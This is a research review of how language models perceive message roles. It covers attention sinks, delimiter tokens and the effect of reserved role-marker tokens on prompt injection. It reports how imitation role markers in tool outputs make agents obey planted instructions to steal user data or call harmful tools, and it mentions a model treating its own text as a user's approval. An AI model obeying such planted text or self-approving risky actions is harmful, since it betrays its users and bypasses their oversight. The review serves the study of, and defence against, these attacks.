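In the agent trials, the command was identical every time, yet the agent almost never obeyed it when Userness was low and usually obeyed it when Userness was high. If the agent had resisted only by recognising the command's content, its resistance would have been about the same under every frame. The model seems to take the role into account but can get the role wrong. This complicates Ye and colleagues' conclusion that current models resist attacks through memorisation. Memorisation may still explain some of the refusals at high Userness, and it may matter more in models with more training against attacks.

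Gupta and Tembey (2026) provide outside evidence from two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They compared several ways of detecting planted commands from a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format, and separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those that failed. The figures below are AUROCs for distinguishing attacks from the harmless inputs.

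| Measure | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield is a classifier trained to detect inputs that contain a planted command. It responded more strongly to failed attacks, as we would expect if a model often refuses the attacks it detects. The role probe responded more strongly to successful attacks, which fits Ye and colleagues' account, though the gap for Gemma was small.

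Attention Tracker, which measures how far selected heads shift attention away from the original instruction, separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than the role probe did. This is plausible because it measures whether the planted command is already influencing the position where the reply starts, while a role score describes the text itself and so is less directly related to the reply.

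Gupta and Tembey did not directly replicate Ye and colleagues' work. They put both the task and the outside content in the user's message, with plain-text labels between them. They also scored Systemness, in what they call an exploratory adaptation, whereas Ye and colleagues measured Userness in their agent trials. Gupta and Tembey's results support a link between role scores and obedience, but they can't show whether style outweighs markers, because the outside content never had a tool marker.

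### What roles are for

Ye and colleagues argue that patching attacks one by one does not work well, and would be a poor substitute for role perception even if it did. According to their less technical account, human testers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against leading models from late 2025 that scored almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks. In a test from May 2026, automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced both, but memorisation would explain why models do better on fixed tests than against attackers who adapt.

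Memorisation also has a drawback when it succeeds. If a model can't identify where a request to upload a file came from, it can only assess whether the request looks dangerous, so it must apply the same caution when its own user asks for an upload. Whether it follows an instruction then depends on how acceptable the instruction seems, not on whether the person giving it is entitled to do so. Similarly, a model that learns to discount text resembling its own reasoning may also give less weight to its real reasoning, which would then be a less reliable guide to why it acted.

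Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real instruction. This matters most for agents, because people approve risky actions through user messages, and an agent that mistakes its own words for the user's could approve such actions itself.

The early language models of around 2020 had no roles. A model asked what 1+1 is might continue with another question, so people began writing "User:" and "Assistant:" in their prompts to make an answer the likely continuation. Developers later turned these labels into markers that software inserts, and added roles for tools and reasoning as they needed them. The same few markers now have to indicate whom to trust, which text may be hostile, what character the assistant has and what kind of text to write next.

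Ye and colleagues propose that, in all these uses, roles separate competing objectives so that developers can train for each one independently. Reasoning benefits from false starts and backtracking, while a final answer should be short and clear. If both are in the same stream, a reward for concise answers also discourages exploration. A separate reasoning role lets developers train the two differently.

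They explain the other boundaries similarly. The model has to produce the assistant's text but only understand the user's, so the training loss leaves out user tokens. The model should act on user text but treat tool text as information. Role confusion occurs when these separations fail, and prompt injection is the case where the failure concerns authority.

The principle explains the split between reasoning and answers well, but it also reveals a weakness at the boundary between user and tool text, which matters most for security. The loss treats user and tool tokens alike because the model isn't trained to write either. The model has to learn the difference from the replies in its training examples. If those examples rarely include tool text that sounds like a user, the model can produce the right replies without relying on the role tags.

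The principle also suggests new roles. Coding agents often write a plan and then abandon it partway through a task. Ye and colleagues point out that the plan usually returns to the model as tool output, which models are trained to treat as passing information. They suggest a separate planning role whose text the model would learn to treat as a commitment. They added this general theory after the conference version of their paper and present the proposals as speculative. If models infer roles mainly from style, a planning tag alone would probably not be enough. Developers would also have to train on plans written in many styles and on text that sounds like a plan but isn't one.

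## Whether delimiters are idle sinks or stores of context

Ye and colleagues found that role markers have only a weak effect on how a model represents the words after them. This could be because heads attend to markers mainly when no other token is relevant. But the experiments on refusal suggest that some template tokens collect information about the conversation and pass it on. The same disagreement exists about delimiters in general, including punctuation, the separators in older models and the markers around images, some of which researchers have studied for much longer.

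### What each account predicts

If a delimiter is an idle sink, its value vectors should be short, so a head gets almost nothing from attending to it. Replacing its hidden state with the state from another text should hardly change the output, and a decoder trained on the delimiter's hidden states should recover little of the preceding text. If the delimiter stores context, its value vectors should differ between texts and be long enough to affect the head's output. Replacing its hidden state should carry facts from one text into another, and a decoder should recover some of the preceding text.

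Deleting the token is a less useful test because both accounts predict that it will harm the model. Even an idle sink takes up attention weight that would otherwise go to irrelevant tokens, which is why Llama-3.1-8B failed at mathematics when Rulli and colleagues blocked its strongest sink.

A token's value vector could also have a large norm but be the same in every text. The token would then shift the output of every head that attends to it without holding any information about the conversation.

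### The separator in BERT

BERT has no causal mask, so each token can attend to the whole input. The input starts with a classification token and has a separator token after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues measured attention in all 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens, each with two separators. If attention were spread evenly, the separators would receive about 1/64 of it. In layers 6 to 10 they received more than half.

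Clark and colleagues considered whether the separator might store a summary of its passage. To build one, the separator would have to attend broadly to the passage, but it placed more than 90% of its attention on itself and the other separator. Specialised heads also seemed to use the separator as an idle sink. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, and in that head, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators had almost no effect on BERT's prediction error.

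Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much each token contributes by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its vector after the value and output matrices. By this measure, separators contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so heads that attended strongly to a separator tended to get a short vector from it.

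The evidence is less clear for the classification token. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it also contributed little, but *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) found a different result after removing the part of the attention pattern that the value vectors cancel out. Removing it reduced the weight on separators and punctuation but not on the classification token. In the last layer, the classification token's attention is about as broad as if it were spread evenly over 49 tokens. BERT's training used this token's final state to judge whether the second passage followed the first, which encouraged it to collect context, whereas no training objective used the separator in this way. In chat models, the template region before a reply is more like the classification token than the separator, because the reply starts from it.

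### What punctuation holds

BERT's separators appear in every input and have no meaning in ordinary text. Punctuation does, and the evidence that it stores context is stronger. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested how much earlier text they could recover from a single token. They combined the token's hidden states from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding words from it. The score was the reconstruction loss:

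$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

A lower loss means more of the context can be recovered from a token's hidden state. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners and punctuation had the lowest losses, and nouns had some of the highest. This makes sense if a noun's hidden state mostly has to represent the noun, while a comma's has room for other information. However, a trained decoder can extract information the model itself never uses.

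To test whether these tokens affect performance, the team deleted them from the input of four models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on MMLU and BABILong-4k, in which the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. The losses below are in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Deleted from the input | Loss on MMLU | Loss on BABILong-4k |
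|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Articles | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Common function words | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 2.4 | 4.5 |

Deleting punctuation did over three times as much damage on the long texts, which is consistent with punctuation helping the model remember. For function words the difference was small. But deleting punctuation also removes sentence boundaries, which may be especially hard to guess when isolated facts are mixed into long passages from books, and it produces text of a kind the models rarely saw in training. The results therefore show that models need these tokens, but don't establish that they use them as memory.

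In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by leaving the text intact and changing hidden states. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. In one test, they set the states of all periods and the question mark to zero after a given layer, and took a collapse in accuracy to mean that punctuation was necessary at that layer. In the other, they set all the other states to zero, and concluded that punctuation was sufficient if accuracy survived.

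In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of 12 layers. The same was true in only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers. It was true in none of Gemma's layers, although punctuation was sufficient in three of them.

Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was enough by itself in the last five layers. But the question mark is also the last token of the prompt, so it would probably hold the answer whatever symbol was there. The periods, which were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers, are better evidence. Setting states to zero also puts a model in an unusual condition. In one GPT-2 layer, accuracy was high with only the question mark intact and fell as the team restored more ordinary words while leaving the periods at zero.

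Swapping states between texts is a cleaner test of storage. The team took the first period's state from a prompt that began "Ben is purple", inserted it at the period after "Dave is nice" and asked whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the inserted text slightly more than 20% of the time in most layers, but about 60% of the time at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the words of the sentence stopped affecting the answer at about the same depth, which suggests the information had moved from the words to the period. Gemma showed almost no effect.

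A period can therefore store the content of its sentence, but it does not do so in every model. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma's longer context window, or its training on the outputs of a larger model, might explain the difference. Differences in fine-tuning may also have contributed, because the team updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained only small add-on matrices for the other two models.

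### Delimiters between images

Image delimiters fit neither account well. Models that accept several images put a delimiter before and after each one, but they still mix up details from different images. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding Through Delimiter Token Scaling*, found that each image's tokens attended strongly to that image's own delimiter and much less to the others, whereas a typical sink attracts attention from the whole sequence.

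Lee and colleagues also measured how much each delimiter adds to the heads' outputs. For tokens in the third image, the third delimiter's contribution was about 15 times as large as the second's and 30 times as large as the first's. All tokens of an image thus receive roughly the same addition, which they describe as a tag. Deleting the delimiters lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and so did replacing them with other special tokens, including the chat marker that opens a message. If the delimiters were only idle sinks, replacing them with other special tokens would not have lowered accuracy like this.

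An opening delimiter can label its image by adding the same vector to every token inside, but it cannot summarise the image because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. An opening role marker could label the words of a message in the same way, and this might explain the weak marker effect that Ye and colleagues measured.

Lee and colleagues then strengthened the tag by multiplying the delimiters' hidden states by a constant greater than one, without training. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this roughly halved attention from the third image to the first two and left attention within the third image almost unchanged. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 42.4% on MuirBench, a test with several images per question, and from 59.9% to 63.1% on another test, Mantis. The 32-billion-parameter version gained only 0.7 points on MuirBench, and a few scores for other models fell slightly. In summaries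 of several news articles, the method improved word overlap by at most a quarter of a point. Amplifying role markers alone would therefore probably do little to separate speakers in text.

### What the first token contributes

Some researchers argue that even the first token does more than absorb unneeded attention. *BOS Summary* cites work suggesting that sinks carry global information. One example is Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, which examined models that process video, audio and text together.

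Yoo and colleagues removed heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time. Removing a head in layer 16 with a sink score of 0.88 (out of 1) lowered results on two hallucination tests by a combined 2.7 points. Removing one in layer 15 with a score of 0.76 raised them by a combined 1.4 points. They conclude that heads that attend heavily to a sink are not always redundant and that the sink's value vector must have some function. Only the first conclusion follows, because a head can be idle at most tokens and important at a few, like the Gemma head that responds to apostrophes.

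They also observed that the sink's value vector is short but has a consistent direction, so the sink adds a similar vector to every token that attends to it. Turning other tokens' head outputs towards this direction improved three test scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points and reduced attention to the sink. This suggests the model uses the added vector.

Such a vector is global in that it reaches every token, but it does not summarise the input. When Yoo and colleagues let the sink attend to later tokens, its head outputs hardly changed and accuracy rose by at most 0.25 points. *BOS Summary* fills the first token with information about the prompt, which raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting in four vision-language models. This gain is about as large as the reported standard deviations. If it is real, later tokens can use the first position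 as a store once it holds information about the prompt.

### Which template tokens are sinks

Few studies have directly measured sinks at chat-template tokens, and fewer have measured value vectors there. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest measurements. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model distilled from R1, the beginning-of-sequence token and the two template tokens after it were all sinks. Their hidden states had norms several orders of magnitude larger than those of normal tokens, but their keys and values had smaller norms. The two template tokens therefore fit the idle account, since they attract attention and have small value vectors.

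Wong and colleagues also counted sinks in many other models. Most, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, had one such early sink per text, while several distilled DeepSeek models had two or three. But they gave every model texts that DeepSeek had written, so the counts are weak evidence about how other models treat their own markers.

An appendix to *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) lists attention scores for individual markers in the ChatML format, relative to an average token:

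| Token or marker | Attention relative to average |
|---|---|
| Opening marker with "system" | 1,042 |
| Opening marker with "assistant" | 2.6 |
| Line break | 2.5 |
| Opening marker with "user" | 2.0 |
| Closing marker | 2.0 |
| Period | 1.6 |

The system marker's score is about 400 times that of any other entry, probably because it opens the sequence. The user and assistant markers received about as much attention as a line break. These figures come from only ten samples and don't include value vectors, but they suggest that being a role marker does not by itself make a token a strong sink.

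Reasoning markers seem to attract even less attention. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that answer tokens in three distilled DeepSeek models attended noticeably to the beginning-of-sequence token but very little to the markers that open and close the reasoning.

*House of Cards* (2024) reports that placing a beginning-of-sequence token first can cause the first delimiter to lose its massive activation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models had massive activations only when this token was present. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that chat tuning left massive activations largely in place in LLaMA2 and Mistral but removed them from the line break in Mixtral-8x7B. If a template starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, later markers may therefore be less likely to have massive activations, which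 would leave them freer to hold other information.

Some evidence suggests that template tokens hold useful information. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to describe the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models as combinations of a few learned features, and found features that are highly active at template markers. Moderately amplifying these features improved the models' answers, while strong amplification caused repetition. This shows that the features affect the output, but not that they do so through the marker positions.

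### One token in both parts

A token can change from one function to the other as it passes through the layers. Besides the early sinks, Wong and colleagues found what they call secondary sinks, often at line breaks and digits. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, these tokens behaved normally until layer 22, so they could collect information and pass it on like any other token. A feed-forward network then turned their hidden states towards that of the first token, and they became sinks for two to 22 layers.

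The best evidence that chat-template tokens can serve as both attention sinks and stores of context comes from Qwen-Image, an image generator. Its language model encodes the user's prompt inside a chat template, and a diffusion transformer attends to the encoded text while turning noise into a picture. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the five template tokens after the prompt. On 553 short prompts, these tokens received 19% of the image tokens' attention, while all the words of the prompt together received 4.6%.

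The template tokens contain little information about the prompt when they leave the language model. Researchers averaged the tokens' states over 100 prompts and substituted that average for the tokens' states in 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the new and original pictures was 0.99, although a few pictures changed drastically.

Inside the image generator, the same tokens appear to acquire information about the object. Li and colleagues first tested whether the heads that attend to the prompt carry the object's identity. They copied queries, keys and values, one head at a time, from a run that drew a banana into one that drew an apple. Starting with the heads that attended most to the prompt didn't transfer the banana, but when they started with those that attended least, copying only about 18% of the 1,440 heads turned the apple into a banana. This shows that heads with little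 attention to the prompt carry the object's identity, but those heads may attend to the image instead of the template tokens.

To find out where the template tokens get their content, the team then blocked the tokens' attention to either the prompt or the developing image, in more and more layers. The model still drew the requested apple when attention to the prompt was blocked, but the apple disappeared once attention to the image was blocked in the first two layers. Li and colleagues infer that the prompt's meaning enters the image in the first layer, that the template tokens take it from the image in the second, and that later layers use those tokens as a store. However, blocking attention to the image may also disturb the template tokens in other ways.

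A pruning test suggests that the template tokens serve as a sink for some heads and a store for others. Researchers removed 288 heads during the last 80% of the generation steps. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.6% when these were the heads that attended most to the template tokens, and to 51.3% when they were chosen at random. Heads that attend to template tokens are therefore more dispensable than average, as the idle-sink account predicts, but removing them still lowers accuracy.

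The image generator has no causal mask and doesn't need to track speakers, so this result may not carry over to chat models. Still, together with the secondary sinks, it is good evidence that whether a token is idle or stores context is not fixed. The two functions probably conflict within a layer when a massive activation is present, because normalisation then removes most of what is specific to the token. One token can plausibly serve both functions in different layers, or in different heads when there is no such activation. Testing this for a role marker in the middle of a conversation would require comparing its value vectors across heads and layers, and swapping them between conversations that differ only in who is speaking.

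## Whether a role marker works through its reserved token or its text

A role marker has readable text and a reserved token whose learned vector the model receives. In normal use the two always occur together, so a chat model could depend on either. If template tokens determine how the model behaves, a marker should lose much of its effect when the tokenizer splits its text into ordinary subwords. If models instead infer roles from how text sounds, the split should matter little, because the wording stays the same.

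Role labels can change a model's behaviour even without an attacker. In the experiments of *The Self-Correction Illusion*, models had a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in their own reasoning and were then told to check their work. They explicitly rejected the claim more often when it was repeated in a user message, a tool output or a system message. The best placement raised the rejection rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 17% of the time without the repetition, 40% when the repeated claim had a wrapper that named no role, and 70% when it was in a system message with a memory tag.

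Each of these rates comes from only 30 tasks. Moving the claim to another role changed both the text and the token ids of the markers around it, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

### Three encodings of the same text

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, kept the text fixed and changed only the token ids. Their cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a simulated tool output that contains a planted instruction. They put imitation role markers around the instruction, which made it look like a new turn. To measure how much authority the markers gave the instruction, they counted how often the agent's next output called the tool named in the instruction.

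Every prompt in the main comparison decoded to exactly the same text, in one of three encodings:

- **Reserved:** each imitation marker enters the model as its reserved token.
- **Split:** each marker enters as ordinary subwords.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved tokens, but ordinary words at the start of the tool output break into extra pieces until the prompt has as many tokens as in Split.

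The third encoding is necessary because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, depending on the model, and a longer sequence might change behaviour by itself. The identity gap compares the two encodings of equal length:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{Matched}} - S_{\text{Split}}$$

Here $S$ is the percentage of cases in which the agent follows the planted instruction. In the "direct harm" cases, where the instruction names a harmful tool, GLM-4.5 followed it 71.1% of the time under Matched and 11.1% under Split, so the identity gap is 60 points. Removing the reserved tokens eliminated about 84% of the successes, even though the text stayed the same. The success rate under Reserved was 71.5%, so the extra tokens alone lowered it by only 0.4 points.

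Matched is a conservative control. It breaks words into pieces that the tokenizer would never produce, whereas Split uses the tokenizer's standard encoding of the marker's characters. If these unusual pieces impair the model's performance, they lower the Matched rate and make the gap look smaller.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three to five runs on 400 cases. In the "data stealing" cases, the planted instruction is for the agent to send out the user's data. Plaintext replaces the imitation markers with role labels in plain words, so its text differs from that of the other three.

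| Model | Cases | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
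| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

In three of the four model families, the gap is between 39 and 66 points. In Qwen3-8B it is about 8 points for direct harm and indistinguishable from zero for data stealing. Most of the markers' effect in that model comes from their text, since the split markers still beat plain role labels by about 50 points. When Zhan and colleagues slightly altered the text of the split markers without changing their length or token count, success in the direct-harm cases fell by 39 points in Qwen3-8B but changed by less than 5 points in Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B.

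The gap somewhat overstates the value of the reserved token in two of the models, Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B. In both, a split marker worked worse than plain role labels, so part of the gap comes from the harm done by splitting the marker. Reserved markers outperform plain labels by 47 points for Llama-3.1 on direct harm and by 19 points for Seed-OSS-36B on data stealing.

The gap is also smaller in longer tasks. AgentDojo runs an agent through several steps and counts an attempt as successful only if the agent achieves the planted goal. On 409 pairings of a user's task with a planted one, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. A smaller set that included Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B gave gaps of 3.5 to 25.5 points. Planted instructions succeed less often overall in AgentDojo, which leaves less room for a difference.

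### When reasoning replaces the reserved token

Qwen3-8B normally writes a block of reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed this block, the identity gap on direct harm rose from 8 to 50 points, mostly because success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. Success with reserved markers rose slightly. In Qwen3-32B, the gap rose from 18 to 35 points.

In GLM-4.5 the gap moved by only 2 to 4 points, but the success rate with split markers was already too low to fall much further. The pattern was the same in relative terms, as suppressing the reasoning removed 60% to 99% of the successes without reserved tokens but only 5% to 16% of those with them.

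Zhan and colleagues infer that the reserved token directly makes the model treat what follows as a new turn, whereas with subwords the model has to work this out from the text. A reasoning model could therefore show a small identity gap even if it makes use of the reserved token, because it can reach the same result more slowly from the subwords.

### How much splitting text matters by itself

Research on unusual tokenisations supports the assumption that splitting words does little harm. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly split whole prompts into smaller tokens than the tokenizer would produce. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B retained 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Even with every character as a separate token, the three models retained 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Splitting only the markers caused a much larger drop, removing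 about 59% of Llama-3.1's successes on direct harm, although the two measures differ.

Models can handle split words because their early layers put the pieces back together, a process that *From Tokens to Words* (2024) described in detail. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to locate this process in Llama 2 7B. They took words that the tokenizer stores whole and split each into two pieces. Attention in the second layer brings information about the first piece to the second piece, and the feed-forward network combines the two into something close to the whole word. This worked when "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", which left the model's predictions almost the same, but it failed for "advance" and "d", where the model treated the "d" as the start of a new word and predicted "raft".

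A model could in principle rebuild a role marker in the same way, but it has had much less chance to learn how. Many words occur in training text both whole and in pieces, for example because of typos, while a marker normally occurs only as its reserved token. This is an inference, since Busigin and Pinter did not test markers. It would explain why split markers keep so little of their effect in Llama-3.1, but not why they keep so much in Qwen3-8B.

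An average can hide the limits of a model's robustness to retokenization. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tried all 526 possible single splits in 20 sentences with the base version of OLMo-2-7B. The median split lowered the probability of the expected continuation by about 10%, and 39% of the splits raised it, but the worst split made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

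The loss also varies by language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that it averaged about 10% across languages in Gemma-3-12B, 11% in Qwen3-8B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. It was larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

Since one badly placed split can do a lot of damage, the location of the extra tokens in Matched might matter. They are usually about 25 tokens before the first marker, while Split disturbs the marker itself. Zhan and colleagues therefore also tested extra tokens directly before and directly after the marker. Splitting the words before it caused a drop of at most 1.7 points. When the words after it were split, the drop was up to 14.5 points in Llama-3.1 and less than 3 points in the other models. Even in Llama-3.1, a gap of 44 points remained on direct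 harm, so disruption near the marker explains only a small part of the effect.

### Replacing the vector at the marker's position

The identity gap shows that the reserved token matters, but a split marker still differs from a reserved one in its number of tokens and their arrangement. Zhan and colleagues removed this difference by keeping the whole Reserved sequence and replacing only the input vector at each marker's position. They tried three replacements: the mean of the vectors for the marker's subwords, the vector of the ordinary token closest to the reserved one, and the vector of a different reserved token. These are the success rates on all 510 direct-harm cases, in percent:

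| Vector at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own (Reserved) | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| Another reserved token's | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| Nearest ordinary token's | 78.2 | 98.4 |
| Mean of the marker's subwords | 76.9 | 58.4 |
| For comparison: Split | 78.2 | 39.8 |

The mean of the subword vectors did not reproduce the effect in either model, but another reserved token's vector kept nearly all of it. In Llama-3.1, the nearest ordinary vector worked just as well, so a suitable vector at that position is enough, whether or not it comes from a reserved token. The Qwen3-8B result is less informative because only about six points separate Reserved from Split in this experiment.

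The reserved tokens used as substitutes in this test don't name a speaker. The one in Qwen3 marks the end of a text, and the one in Llama-3.1 introduces a call to a built-in tool. If their vectors work as well as the marker's own, the effect probably doesn't depend on information about a particular role.

Zhan and colleagues found further support for this by changing the role named in the imitation turn from system to user and leaving everything else in place. The identity gap on direct harm fell from 57.7 to 55.2 points in Llama-3.1 and from 9.1 to 8.3 in Qwen3-8B. In these models, an ordinary word names the role, and the reserved tokens mark only the boundary. The models therefore seem to use the reserved tokens to detect a new turn, not to identify the speaker.

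GLM-4.5, which gives each role its own reserved token, behaved differently. When the imitation turn named the user, the gap between reserved and split markers fell from 59 to 34 points. Success with reserved markers stayed about the same, but success with split markers rose from 11.4% to 35.8%. So in GLM-4.5, the role does affect how well a marker's text works without its reserved token.

### What instruction tuning adds

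If the vector gets its force from marking the start of real turns, post-training should be the stage that gives it this force. Zhan and colleagues tested this on three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Base models don't end their turns properly, so counting tool calls in their output would not work. Instead, the team supplied the beginning of a tool call and compared the scores for the next token:

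$$m = z_{\text{planted}} - z_{\text{user}}$$

Here $z_{\text{planted}}$ is the score (logit) for the first token of the tool the planted instruction names, and $z_{\text{user}}$ is the score for the tool the user's task requires. The identity gap, measured in logits, is $m$ under Matched minus $m$ under Split.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
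| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

In all three pairs, instruction tuning increased the model's preference for reserved markers. None of the base models clearly preferred them, and two of the three gave the planted tool a higher relative score when the markers were split. Tuning did not significantly change the effect of the extra tokens in any pair. This is good evidence that the reserved token gets its authority from training on conversations.

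The size of the logit gap is harder to interpret. A gap of 0.33 multiplies the odds of the planted tool over the user's tool by only 1.4, yet Seed-OSS-36B has an identity gap of nearly 59 points when it generates freely. This may be because the team used the opening of a Qwen3 tool call for every model, and Seed-OSS-36B learned a different format.

Training can also give plain text some of the functions of a marker. Zheng and colleagues found that base models treat unusual tokenisation like bad spelling and imitate it, and that instruction tuning stops this. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the improvement depended on a template that separated the instruction from the reply. Without one, the share of common English words in the replies dropped from 79% to 7%. A template with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer" also worked, so a reserved token is evidently not essential for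 keeping the reply separate from the style of the prompt.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

In an earlier experiment, from *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability that Qwen3-8B would make the planted tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. This suggested that the model responds to tag-like syntax and not to particular special tokens.

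Zhan and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to their own data. Like the earlier experimenters, they selected cases that succeeded with reserved markers and failed with plain labels. Splitting the markers into characters lowered the probability only from 99.998% to 99.860% in Qwen3-8B, but from 95.5% to 55.7% in Llama-3.1. Every Qwen3-8B case had started above 99%, so the measure could not show a moderate weakening of the markers.

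When Qwen3-8B generated freely, the same splitting reduced its success rate by 54 points. The probability measure misses this drop partly because it scores only the choice of tool once a call has begun, so it doesn't fall when the model would have called no tool at all. The earlier emphasis on syntax still has some support in Qwen3-8B, where standard subwords preserve most of the markers' effect, but the measure can't rule out a contribution from the reserved token.

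### How this fits with the role probes

Ye and colleagues found that a role probe still classifies user text inside real tool markers as user text. This can be compatible with an identity gap of 60 points, because the probe is applied only to the words inside a segment, not to the marker tokens, whereas the gap measures a marker's effect on the model's behavior. A reserved token could signal a new turn through its own hidden state, which later tokens can attend to, and still have little effect on how the model represents the words that follow. The chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found at template tokens make this route plausible.

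The choice of models may also explain part of the difference. Qwen3 is the only model family in which Ye and colleagues ran role probes and Zhan and colleagues measured the identity gap, and it is the one in which Zhan's team found that the marker's text matters most. Ye and colleagues also raised the Userness of a planted command in gpt-oss-20b by imitating the role headers of other chat models. Those headers would mostly have reached the model as ordinary subwords, so a marker's text can influence role scores without its reserved token.

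The evidence still conflicts on what makes a model obey. If obedience depends on the role the model assigns to a command, as Ye and colleagues argue, a change in encoding that alters the success rate by 60 points should also clearly change the command's role scores. If it does, reserved markers affect role representation much more in Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B than in the models Ye and colleagues probed. If it doesn't, role scores miss a major cause of obedience. Running role probes on the planted instruction under Reserved, Split and Matched would show which is true, but neither team did this.

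The results also conflict over markers that appear late in the input. When Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly marked system prompt 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation, gpt-oss-20b represented it with only about 5% Systemness. The imitation system turns in the InjecAgent cases also came after other text, yet their reserved markers had a large effect on behaviour. Both results could hold if these markers affect behaviour by opening a new turn rather than by making the text look like a system message, as the test with the user role suggests. However, Ye and colleagues did not report whether gpt-oss-20b obeyed the late system prompt, and Zhan and colleagues did not measure the identity gap in that model.

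## Whether attention sinks explain role confusion and sensitivity to position

Reserved markers can change a chat model's behaviour a lot while barely affecting the role the model assigns to the words after them. Attention sinks might explain this, since attention heads could get the speaker's identity from a heavily attended marker without copying that information to every word. Sinks might also explain why an instruction's position affects how strongly the model follows it, because the strongest sink is usually the first token.

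### What a sink-based explanation of roles needs

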